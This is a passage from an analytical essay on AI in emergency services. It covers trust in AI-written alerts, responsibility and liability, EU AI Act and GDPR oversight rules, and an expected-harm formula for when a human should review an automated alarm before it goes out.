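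An example from New Mexico shows the attraction. A county had sent an alert that told people to evacuate because of rising water but didn't name the sender, the place or the people who needed to leave. Sutton gave it to software from the company EM1, which produced a clearer version in a few seconds. The new alert told people to head for higher ground and not to walk or drive through the water. The software left blanks for the location and the evacuation area because the original didn't include them.

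Someone who knew the county still had to fill in those blanks. A well-written alert can also give bad instructions, such as telling people on a ground floor to stay at home during a flood. EM1's executives say its model writes better alerts than almost any emergency manager, but this is a company's claim about its own product. None of its roughly 100 customers was using it to automate extreme weather alerts.

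The public might trust a clear alert less if they knew software had written it. Ginny Katz, who advises disaster officials on technology, told Grist that people trust what seems authentic and caring, and that AI-generated content doesn't feel authentic. Faster drafting could also lead to more alerts, and people might tire of them. But experts told Grist it was too early to know how AI-written content was affecting trust in government.

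An official who hides the use of AI could avoid that reaction for a while. But the agency might lose more trust after the next inaccurate graphic, because residents would learn about the mistake and the chatbot at the same time.

### Can explanations create justified trust?

Explaining a system's advice can make people follow bad advice as well as good. Designers often hope that explanations will increase trust, but trust is justified only if it is higher when the advice is right than when it is wrong.

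Suppose software advises an officer on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. The officer can follow the advice or do the opposite:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
| Persuasive explanation | 68 of 80 | 11 of 20 | 77 |
| Explanation that reveals errors | 68 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 85 |

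These numbers are invented. The persuasive explanation improves her decisions only because the software is usually right, and she would do even better by following it every time, which would give 80 correct decisions. With the third kind of explanation, her judgement improves on always following the software. A survey that measured only her trust in the software might favour the persuasive explanation, because it leads her to follow the software most often.

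Experiments suggest that explanations can either increase or reduce people's reliance on an AI's wrong answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed in 2023 that explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers if the explanations made those answers much easier to check. Their participants solved mazes, where people can quickly spot a mistake by looking at a highlighted path.

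An explanation such as "the gauge at the upper bridge has risen two metres in an hour" might help a duty officer, because she could phone someone near the bridge to check. Five minutes wouldn't be enough for her to check a list of the 20 factors that contributed to a flood score, though the list might look more thorough.

As part of DARPA's programme, Smith and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in an AI's triage choices. They showed 263 people with no medical training the AI's choices in simulated cases. Some saw an explanation immediately, some had to press a button to see it and some got none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI made the same choice as the participant. People who got no explanation seemed to trust the AI less than those who had the button (odds 0.64 times as high), but this difference could have been due to chance (p = .10).

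Smith and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI. Having no explanation reduced the odds by only about 10% among people who agreed with the AI, compared with 36% among those who disagreed, and that difference could easily be due to chance. The cases also had no correct answers, so the study couldn't show whether anyone's trust was justified.

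This problem is common in research on trust. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that 28 reported greater trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, while only 11 reported a clear improvement in how clinicians used it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk* found that researchers often measured attitudes but less often checked whether people reduced their reliance on a system after its performance fell.

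Openness can also help an attacker, as Benjamin Scharte, one of the ETH Zurich researchers, has cautioned. A terrorist who knew how software ranked emergency reports might send false ones to draw ambulances away from the real attack. A service could tell the public what such a system is meant to do and let independent inspectors examine all of it, but keep from the public any details that an attacker could use.

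### What people do in a real disaster

People's survey answers may be a poor guide to how they behave in real danger. They may obey a machine even though they object to machines making life-or-death decisions, or freeze despite having said they would trust it. Volunteers in the Georgia Tech smoke experiment followed a robot they had just seen make mistakes, although Dietvorst and colleagues' results might have led us to expect them not to.

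Stated intentions can predict some of what people do. After Hurricane Lili in 2002, Kang, Lindell and Prater contacted people who had earlier answered questions about how they would evacuate. Their expectations about practical matters, such as transport and where they would stay, had mostly been accurate. But people on that coast knew what a hurricane evacuation was like. Hardly anyone has had an AI order them out of their home, so people have much less to base a prediction on.

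Participants in the experiments also know who is deciding, but a resident who receives a real alert probably won't know whether a forecaster, a mayor or software sent it. They may not care at first, but the question will matter a great deal if a neighbour dies. A survey about an imaginary patient can't predict how the town will react then.

Emergency services could learn more by watching what people do. During evacuation drills, they could randomly vary whether a message names a local official or an automatic system as its source, then measure how many people leave and how quickly. Drills lack real danger, so they would also need to study actual alerts, including whether people respond to the next one after a false alarm.

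## Who answers for the decision, and what does the law require?

A common argument for giving humans the final call is that if a neighbour dies after a late warning, people will know who made the decision. The argument holds only if that person had a real chance to decide well, which isn't always true.

### The responsibility gap

We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it. Responsibility is easy to assign for a siren wired to a river gauge, because if it sounds too late, someone probably set the level too high. But when software learns from data, the programmers never wrote the rule it follows, and the operator can't predict what it will do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in a 2004 paper that when such software makes a fatal mistake, nobody may have had enough control to deserve the blame. He called this a responsibility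 gap.

Robert Sparrow's "Killer Robots" (2007) applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon was unpredictable, and the commander who sent it out didn't choose whom it killed. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a war can be just only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons.

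His conclusion doesn't apply directly to rescue, because a flood can kill people without anyone being at fault, and a service that fails to reach someone didn't intend to kill them. But the service still owes the family an explanation, and saying that the software decided doesn't provide one.

One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for choosing to use an unpredictable machine. Dog owners can't foresee when their dog will bite, but in many countries they have to pay if it does. A council that connects untested software to its sirens knows enough to deserve blame for that choice, even if nobody could have predicted the particular mistake the software made.

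Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility: blame, the duty to explain a decision, the duty of officials to account for it in public, and the duty to prevent harm. A town could assign most of these in advance. The supplier might pay compensation, the emergency manager explain what happened and the council correct the threshold, without anyone having to approve each siren. Blame is harder to assign, because if everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves it. That can also happen when a person decides, and the Valencia proceedings show that guilt can be hard to prove in those cases too.

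### Taking the blame without having control

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, pointed out in 2019 that putting a human in charge can make responsibility less fair. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame when the whole system fails, which protects the company that built it and the managers who bought it.

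One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was closed and cut back the emergency cooling. Much of the blame fell on them, although the panel had misled them.

Responsibility was less clear in a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. They also faulted Uber for doing too little about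 the inattention that sets in when a person supervises a machine for hours.

Courts can hold people other than the person at the controls responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision because they had tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone at night. The controller never stood trial. A man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him in 2004.

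SAPEA wants people to be "ultimately in charge" of AI in crises and "thus responsible" for decisions made with it. But Elish's cases show that a supervisor can be in charge on paper while the system's design leaves her unable to change the outcome, so her title alone doesn't make her responsible. The Straits Times column that quotes Elish adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control, presumably because it discourages people from adding other safeguards.

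### Green's criticism of oversight laws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that they rely on people to catch errors that the evidence suggests people often miss. He also thought the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing out that a person checks it. If something goes wrong, the blame moves from the officials who chose the algorithm to the worker using it.

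Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public reviews the proposal. He doesn't conclude that machines should decide alone. An ambulance service that wanted cardiac-arrest alerts would need a trial like the one in Copenhagen, which found no firm evidence that the alerts helped. Such a trial would be a much better test than a sentence in a policy document, but it would be slow and expensive for an emergency office with one employee. Small offices would probably have to rely on trials run elsewhere, even though a system that works in one region may not work in another.

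### Twenty seconds of meaningful control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

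A drunk driver illustrates tracing. He may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a council that connects its siren to one officer's phone, knowing she sometimes has no signal, can be responsible if the siren stays silent while she sleeps.

By the two conditions, the results are mixed for a Copenhagen dispatcher who has about 20 seconds to judge an alert. Software trained to recognise cardiac arrests doesn't factor in that the nearest ambulance is already needed for a badly injured child. The dispatcher can, and she may also hear the supposed victim talking in the background. In such cases, she makes the system as a whole respond to reasons that the software leaves out. But if the alert is based on a pattern she can't hear and comes with no explanation, she has little basis for judging it, and her approval adds almost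 nothing.

The tracing condition is also hard to meet if the dispatcher is the only person who could answer for the decision. She may not know how often the alerts are wrong or who chose the threshold. A medical director who studied the error rates, set the threshold and agreed to answer for it meets the condition much better. The service can help the dispatcher by telling her the error rates, showing her a reason for the alert that she can check during the call, and letting her reject the alert without asking a supervisor.

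So meaningful human control doesn't always require a person to make the final call. An earthquake alert can satisfy both conditions if its engineers understand it and officials chose its thresholds for good reasons. A dispatcher who approves everything may satisfy neither. The conditions don't establish how much control is enough, and SAPEA found no evidence yet on the right level of control for different uses in crisis management.

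### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act starts with what a system is used for rather than who makes the final call. Annex III lists high-risk uses, for which suppliers and users must meet strict requirements. Point 5(d) covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or prioritize their dispatch, or to triage emergency patients. The European Emergency Number Association stresses in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* that the Act regulates these systems but doesn't ban them.

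The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, give examples.

| Software | Status under point 5(d) |
| --- | --- |
| Listens to calls and helps the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies | High-risk |
| Sends crews to a wildfire automatically, or clearly recommends where they should go | High-risk |
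| Sets the order of patients in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance, for a commander who decides where to place crews | Covered, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not covered |
| Models wildfire spread, or monitors weather and earthquakes | Not covered |

The Copenhagen software would be high-risk even though the dispatcher made the decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by adding an approval button. Human review can still help show that a system does only preparatory work. The two wildfire examples differ little, because people may make the final decision in both. A supplier could be tempted to describe a recommendation about where to send crews as "preparatory intelligence".

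Triage software that qualifies as a medical device may be high-risk under a separate part of the Act. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. SAPEA worries that a government could use this exclusion if it treats a terrorist attack as a security matter. However, the exclusion should not cover a system that also handles ordinary ambulance calls, because that system isn't used exclusively for security.

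### Does Article 14 forbid autonomous decisions?

SAPEA reads Article 14 of the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk tasks, even when time is short. The wording is less strict. The version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

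- understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Nothing here requires a person to approve each action. The same article does require approval for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking someone out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. That the EU's lawmakers wrote an approval rule for this use but not for ambulances suggests they left it out deliberately. They also tied the amount of oversight to a system's level of autonomy, which would make little sense if every high-risk system had to wait for permission.

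SAPEA is right that a service couldn't install high-risk dispatch software and leave it unsupervised. But software that sends an ambulance by itself while a dispatcher watches and can recall it seems compatible with the text. The law is less clear if the software acts too fast for anyone to reverse a particular decision. A supervisor could still switch it off before the next call, but Article 14 also refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation". The qualification about what is appropriate and proportionate is open to interpretation, so a court may have to decide.

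Green's criticism applies to Article 14 too. Knowing about automation bias doesn't mean a person can resist it. The article also omits the opposite mistake, ignoring good advice, which was the main problem in the ambulance trials. A regulator could still use the word "effectively" to demand evidence that the oversight works. Article 26 helps by requiring the service using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

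### Automatic alerts may fall outside the rules

Under the draft guidelines, a system that detects an emergency falls within point 5(d) only if its purpose includes deciding when or where to send emergency services. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page likewise excludes seismic monitoring. Software that detects an earthquake and alerts the public without dispatching anyone therefore doesn't seem to fall under Article 14 through point 5(d). A siren that sounds when a river reaches three metres probably isn't an AI system, because the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, and this siren only follows a fixed rule.

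Oddly, software that ranks calls for a nurse to review is high-risk, but software that issues an evacuation order to 10,000 people might not be. One reason is that point 5(d) belongs to a category about access to essential services, which also covers welfare benefits and credit scores. It protects people who ask for help better than people who need to be warned.

The position could change, because the guidelines are a draft and neither they nor the Act directly addresses software that orders an evacuation. The draft suggests that emergency services may include organisations that carry out evacuations, so software that sends the buses could be high-risk. SAPEA assumes that a company that provided flood warnings and damage assessments in Germany in 2021 would now have to meet the high-risk requirements, but the Commission's later examples suggest that those requirements might not cover the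 warnings.

### The new dates

These duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were mostly due to take effect in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

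Systems already on the market before those dates don't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. An ambulance service could therefore buy dispatch software in November 2027 and use it under lighter rules than a neighbour that buys a new system two months later. The Act as passed in 2024 limited this exemption for public authorities, whose older systems had to comply by August 2030.

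### Data protection and the right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Delaying an ambulance because of a caller's risk score could easily qualify. Sounding a siren for a whole town probably wouldn't, because the decision isn't about anyone in particular.

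Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, including one for decisions that a national law authorises with suitable safeguards. The GDPR also allows a service to process personal data to protect someone's life, but that permission isn't an exception to Article 22. A country that wanted software to dispatch ambulances without human involvement would probably need a law that allows this and gives health data extra protection.

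Nominal human approval may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's scoring can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, calculating a risk score that a dispatcher almost always follows might count as an automated decision. No court seems to have applied this to an ambulance service yet.

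SAPEA recommends that people affected by AI decisions in a crisis know about them and be able to ask for human review where feasible. Review would help a family that software wrongly left off an emergency housing list, but it would come too late for a patient who needs an ambulance immediately. In urgent cases, the safeguards have to come before the decision.

The EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors wants further conditions in place before crisis services use AI widely, according to UCP Knowledge Network's *Responsible AI for Disaster Management*. The group's statement, *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025), accompanied the SAPEA review. SAPEA reports that the group recommends assessing cybersecurity, the resilience of the AI and Europe's dependence on outside suppliers. These recommendations are not legally binding.

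### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. The main rules on the federal government's own use of AI are in M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. As in the EU, adding human oversight doesn't take a system out of this category. The memorandum presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact.

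Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. They must also provide a fail-safe where practicable. These rules would still allow a machine to act first if the agency had adequate safeguards. If an agency can't meet the requirements and has no waiver, it must stop using the system.

The memorandum could apply to the Federal Emergency Management Agency or the National Weather Service, but not to a county's dispatch centre. Most American decisions about ambulances and evacuations are local, so they depend mainly on state law, local policy and the county's contract with the supplier.

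### Legal backing for acting on a forecast

Officials also need to know that they are allowed to act on a machine's advice. In India, a district magistrate may have to decide when to evacuate, whom to move and where to take them. At a summit there in February 2026, Sujit Mohanty of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) said that magistrates can't base such decisions on just any app without legal backing and supporting policies, according to Business Standard's *AI usage in disaster management needs legal framework*. Without these, he expects the apps to remain dashboards that decision-makers can't use.

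A government could provide this backing by naming which forecasts are official and stating what an official may do when a forecast passes a set level. Doubts about legal powers helped delay the alert in Valencia, so settling such doubts beforehand could save time even without software. The government should also let the magistrate reject the forecast. Otherwise, a rule meant to protect her when she acts could pressure her to act even when she knows the bridge on the evacuation route has collapsed.

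### Who is liable?

Liability means a court can make someone pay compensation or, under criminal law, punish them. The rules differ between countries, and few court cases involve AI in emergencies, so much of what follows comes from general legal principles.

A dispatcher who follows an approved system often has a good defence, because courts usually ask whether someone acted as a reasonable professional would have. Her defence is weaker if the error was obvious, for instance if she sent the only ambulance to an address she knew was wrong. Her employer usually pays any compensation for her mistakes. Many American states also protect dispatchers from claims unless they were grossly negligent.

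Overriding the system may feel riskier than following it. A Copenhagen dispatcher who overrode 100 alerts would be right roughly 97 times, but in each of the other three, a record would show that she had dismissed a correct alert. With hindsight, a sensible decision could look like negligence. A fair inquiry would judge her decision by what she knew during the call and how reliable the alerts had been until then.

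In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues tested how the public might judge such cases. They asked about 2,000 American adults to consider a doctor who harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. Accepting advice to give standard treatment made the doctor's decision seem more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment offered no similar protection. The participants weren't a real jury and the case was medical, but the result suggests that dispatchers would be safest from blame when the machine and the usual protocol agree, which gives them little guidance when the two disagree and a human check matters most.

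A service can influence these incentives through its choice of which decisions to review. Dispatchers will learn to follow every alert if it investigates only overrides that go wrong, and to ignore alerts if it investigates only needless ambulances. Reviewing a random sample of overrides and ambulance dispatches, including those that turned out well, would be fairer and would show whether the overrides were good decisions.

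The supplier may be liable if the software itself is defective. Under a new EU product liability directive, software counts as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. In some cases, courts can also presume a defect or causal link that is too technically complex to prove. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI.

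### Answering for the threshold

The person who set the alarm threshold may have influenced the outcome more than the dispatcher did, but is harder to sue. If a council sounds its siren when the estimated probability of a flood reaches 5%, the siren will stay silent on nights when the estimate is 4%. If the model is well calibrated, a flood will follow on about one in 25 of those nights. Such a flood doesn't by itself make the council negligent. The council would be more open to criticism if it had copied the supplier's default setting without asking what the number meant, or kept the same threshold after several near misses.

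In the United States, people usually can't sue the federal government over decisions that involve policy judgement, and many states have similar rules. Choosing how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid a missed flood looks like such a decision. So a council might be safe from a lawsuit over the most important choice in the system, which makes it more important that residents can question that choice in public.

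SAPEA says that authorities should set thresholds and priorities before a crisis, whether the forecast comes from AI, a statistical model or an expert. It cites the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed more than 300 people. Less than a week before the earthquake, six scientists and a civil protection official had attended a meeting about a series of tremors, and the official had reassured the public. In 2012 a court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years.

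The scientists could estimate how likely a large earthquake was, but that estimate didn't determine how much risk justified asking people to sleep outdoors. If officials had agreed on a risk threshold beforehand, the scientists would have answered for the estimate and the officials for the threshold. The same division of responsibility would work for a flood siren, whether or not a person has to approve sounding it, provided the council records who chose the threshold and why.

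## Which features of a situation settle who should decide?

A council that has chosen a threshold still has to decide what happens when the estimate passes it. The siren can sound at once, or a person can check the alarm first. Checking prevents some false alarms, but it takes time, and the person will sometimes cancel a real one. A short calculation shows which parts of the context matter for this choice and how much.

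### When a check is worth the delay

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, based on how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, how much harm those errors do, and how common failures are. An emergency service often has to choose instead between a machine that acts at once and the same machine with a person checking its alarms, so it also has to count the harm of waiting for the check.

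The table gives invented values for two cases. The unit of harm doesn't matter as long as it stays the same within a case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Earthquake alert | Hospital evacuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that an alarm is real | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| F | Harm of acting on a false alarm (C in the flood-siren formula) | 0.1 | 5 |
| M | Harm of missing a real emergency | 10 | 20 |
| D | Harm of the delay if the emergency is real | 10 | 0.5 |
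| r | Share of false alarms the reviewer stops | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| w | Share of real alarms the reviewer wrongly cancels | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the machine acts at once, it does avoidable harm only when the alarm is false, so the expected harm is (1 − p)F.

With a reviewer, some false alarms still get through, which adds (1 − p)(1 − r)F. When the alarm is real, she wrongly cancels a share w, at a cost of M each. She approves the rest, but late, at a cost of D each. That adds p[wM + (1 − w)D]. Comparing the two totals, a review reduces harm when

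(1 − p)rF > p[wM + (1 − w)D].

The left side is the harm she prevents by stopping false alarms, and the right side is the harm she causes by cancelling some real alarms and delaying the rest.

For the earthquake alert, the left side is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009 and the right side is 0.9 × (0.5 + 9.5) = 9.0. The review would do a thousand times as much harm as it prevented, so the alert should go out at once. D equals M because an alert that waits for approval arrives after the shaking. With the other values unchanged, a false alert would have to be ten times as bad as a missed earthquake to justify the review.

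For the hospital, the left side is 0.7 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.8 and the right side is 0.3 × (1 + 0.475), or about 0.44. Someone should therefore review the alarm before staff move any patients, unless the reviewer would wrongly cancel more than about 45% of real alarms.

That is a wide margin, but a review helps only if the reviewer can tell real alarms from false ones. Someone who approves every alarm prevents no harm and still causes delay. Someone who decides by tossing a coin stops half the false alarms but also cancels half the real ones, so she prevents 1.75 units of harm and causes about 3.1.

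The answer can also change at the same hospital. When a hurricane is two days away, an hour's review does little harm. If a wildfire is close and the delay would do more than about 8.8 units of harm instead of 0.5, acting at once is better under the formula.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation covers only cases where the machine raises an alarm, so it leaves out the emergencies the machine misses. Copenhagen's software failed to flag 15% of cardiac arrests, and a person who only reviews alarms would never see those calls. Somebody therefore needs the authority to act without an alarm, regardless of the formula's result for cases with one.

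The formula also needs a single value for each kind of harm, and people may disagree about those values. In the hospital example, someone who put the harm of a needless evacuation at 0.5 instead of 5 would want the machine to act at once, even if they accepted every other number. More data about alarms wouldn't settle that disagreement. The formula also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it, so it doesn't show whether a system makes one hillside less safe to protect the rest of the town.

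When a disaster is of a new kind, it is better to prefer actions that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. This doesn't automatically favor letting the person decide, because a new kind of disaster makes r and w less reliable as well as p.

A reviewer's average record may also be a poor predictor of her judgment on a night when she knows something specific, such as that the evacuation bridge is down. She might then see a third option, such as moving patients upstairs, while the formula includes only acting and cancelling.

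Finally, the formula treats each alarm separately, but one wrong threshold can affect thousands. Suppose a setting wrongly downgrades 1% of an ambulance service's 50,000 calls a year. That affects 500 patients, though each decision may look reasonable by itself. Requiring approval for every call would take far more work than checking a random sample. A sample of 300 calls would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was wrongly downgraded. Staff could check it afterwards without delaying anybody, though they would still have to recognise the mistake.

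Speed can also cause trouble between organisations. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Domestic Preparedness), Justin Kates and Emily Martuscello, who both work in emergency planning, imagine a suburb where an AI system predicts a flash flood and alerts residents' phones. A linked navigation app sends them along routes that avoid the water. Residents start leaving while the emergency managers are still meeting, so the managers have to check the routes and match their own messages to advice people are already following.

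The formula would give this system a delay of zero. It wouldn't count the harm if police had closed one of the roads or the official warning told people to stay upstairs. Kates and Martuscello want designers to treat people and machines as one system, in which managers check the forecasts and adjust the evacuation plans. These checks would bring back some delay, so for a flash flood it would be better to agree on the routes and messages before the storm.

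### Levels of automation

Besides choosing who makes the final call, a service can automate some parts of the work and leave others to people. Researchers often describe the possibilities with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in 1978 for undersea vehicles. The table condenses a simplified version from Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003).

| Level | What the computer does |
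| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them or just one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people |

A siren that sounds only after the duty officer approves it is at level 5, and one with a five-minute countdown is at level 6. An earthquake alert is at about level 7.

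Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

| System | Gathering | Analysis | Choice | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake alert | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
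| Defibrillator with a shock button | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | A person presses the button |
| Serious flash-flood warning in the United States | Mostly automatic | Shared | A forecaster | Automatic |
| River gauge in Valencia, 2024 | Automatic | Whoever read the email | Officials | Officials |

The arrangements in the last two rows both leave the choice to people, but they can produce very different delays. Valencia had automated the measurements but not a clear explanation of what they meant for the towns downstream. Better analysis might have helped the officials even if they had kept the final call.

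To choose the levels of automation, Parasuraman and colleagues would first ask how automation affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Then they would consider how reliable the automation is and what happens if it is wrong. For example, if a service automates analysis to save its staff time, the staff could lose the understanding of the river they need to make the choice.

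Automating an early stage can also restrict the later ones. Inagaki describes how some aircraft suppress the engine-fire bell during takeoff until the plane reaches a certain height, such as 400 feet. The pilots remain in charge, but the designers have decided that the pilots shouldn't hear about a fire before then. Software that filters thousands of emergency calls restricts a committee in a similar way, because officials can't act on the reports it keeps from them.

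The scale describes equipment better than it describes authority. Inagaki puts the collision-avoidance system TCAS at level 4 because it suggests a manoeuvre but cannot fly it. He wrote that pilots could disregard the advice if they were sure it was wrong. After the Überlingen collision, the rules required pilots to follow TCAS in almost all cases. TCAS was still at level 4, but pilots had much less freedom to refuse its advice.

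SAPEA points out that models of this kind are also limited because they assume one operator in a stable setting, while a disaster involves many people and machines whose work depends on each other. Raising the level of automation in one control room can make coordination worse elsewhere, as in the imagined suburb.

### Limits on where a system may decide

Before applying the formula, a service needs to decide whether the system should make this kind of decision at all. A moral operational design domain is one way to set that limit.

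The term "operational design domain" comes from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car's makers intend it to drive itself, such as certain roads and weather. Outside those conditions, a human driver is responsible. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) extend the idea from what a system can do to what it ought to do. Their example is a hammer, which someone can use to hit another person but ought to use only for nails.

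Who should decide depends on both what a machine can do and what it should be allowed to do. Emergency software might be able to rank trapped residents by how many years each is likely to live, but a town could forbid it from using that ranking to send boats, however accurate the predictions were. A machine may also be unable to do something it should do. A warning system ought to reach people without phones, but if it works only through phones, somebody else has to warn them.

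Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to write the domain down and build its limits into the system. They borrow methods from aviation, such as geofencing, which keeps a drone out of a set area, and controls that block commands exceeding an aircraft's safe limits. A town could similarly give its flood software access to the siren but not to the system that sends buses to the hospital.

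Moral limits are harder to program. A rule against using age, for example, becomes unclear when two patients' chances of survival differ mainly because of their ages. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the boundary will remain blurred, because people disagree and many moral reasons can't be expressed as numbers. They therefore want people to decide when the system should go outside its domain, and to be able to rule out AI altogether in some contexts.

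They also adopt a principle from Frank Flemisch and colleagues that nobody should have authority over a task they can't do, or responsibility for something they have no authority to control. This applies to both machines and people, except that only people can be responsible. Software that has no information about how ill the patients are shouldn't order them onto a bus, and a mayor who can't interpret a flood forecast isn't a suitable reviewer unless someone beside her can.

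Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these ideas using automated cars and hiring software, not disasters. A car outside the conditions it was designed for can sometimes fall back on a safe state, such as stopping. A flood-warning system may have no safe state, because issuing no warning is also dangerous. Its designers need to decide beforehand whom it will call and what it will do if nobody answers.

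### Five emergency decisions

The table applies these considerations to five kinds of decision. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and local conditions could change them.

| Decision | If the machine acts wrongly | If everyone waits | What a person may know | Arrangement that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch | An ambulance is unavailable for someone else | A cardiac arrest becomes harder to survive each minute | How the caller sounds, conditions at the address | Send at once for the most urgent calls and let a dispatcher recall the crew; have a person approve any refusal |
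| Mass-casualty triage | Rescuers treat the wrong patient first | Patients may die within minutes | Most of the relevant facts | The paramedic decides; software records patients and prompts rechecks |
| Flood warning | People lose sleep and some trust | Little harm on a large river, severe harm in a flash flood | Campers, blocked roads | Countdown with a veto, or no countdown if minutes matter |
| Evacuation | Accidents on the road, and deaths if patients are frail | Little harm days ahead of a hurricane, severe harm near a fire | Who can travel and where they can go | Automatic preparations; a person orders the move unless the danger is immediate |
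| Scarce treatment | One patient loses what another gains | Often little harm for hours, but not always | Facts missing from the record | A publicly agreed rule ranks patients; doctors check it and patients can appeal where time allows |

Only the dispatch row has real figures for a reviewer's errors. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers withheld a full response after 1,519 of about 4,370 false alerts, so r was about 0.35. They failed to recognise 54 of about 940 arrests that the software had flagged, so w was about 0.06. The system hid about half of the alerts, so these are only rough estimates of how well people review them. The break-even point was a missed arrest 28 times as bad as a needless response, and counting any harm from the 20-second delay would lower it.

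In mass-casualty triage, the machine's main weakness is usually missing information. If a paramedic has to examine the patient and enter the findings before the machine can decide, it doesn't save her much time. Wearable sensors could change that by measuring the pulse and breathing of 50 people at once, though the paramedic would still be better able to notice that a sensor had fallen off.

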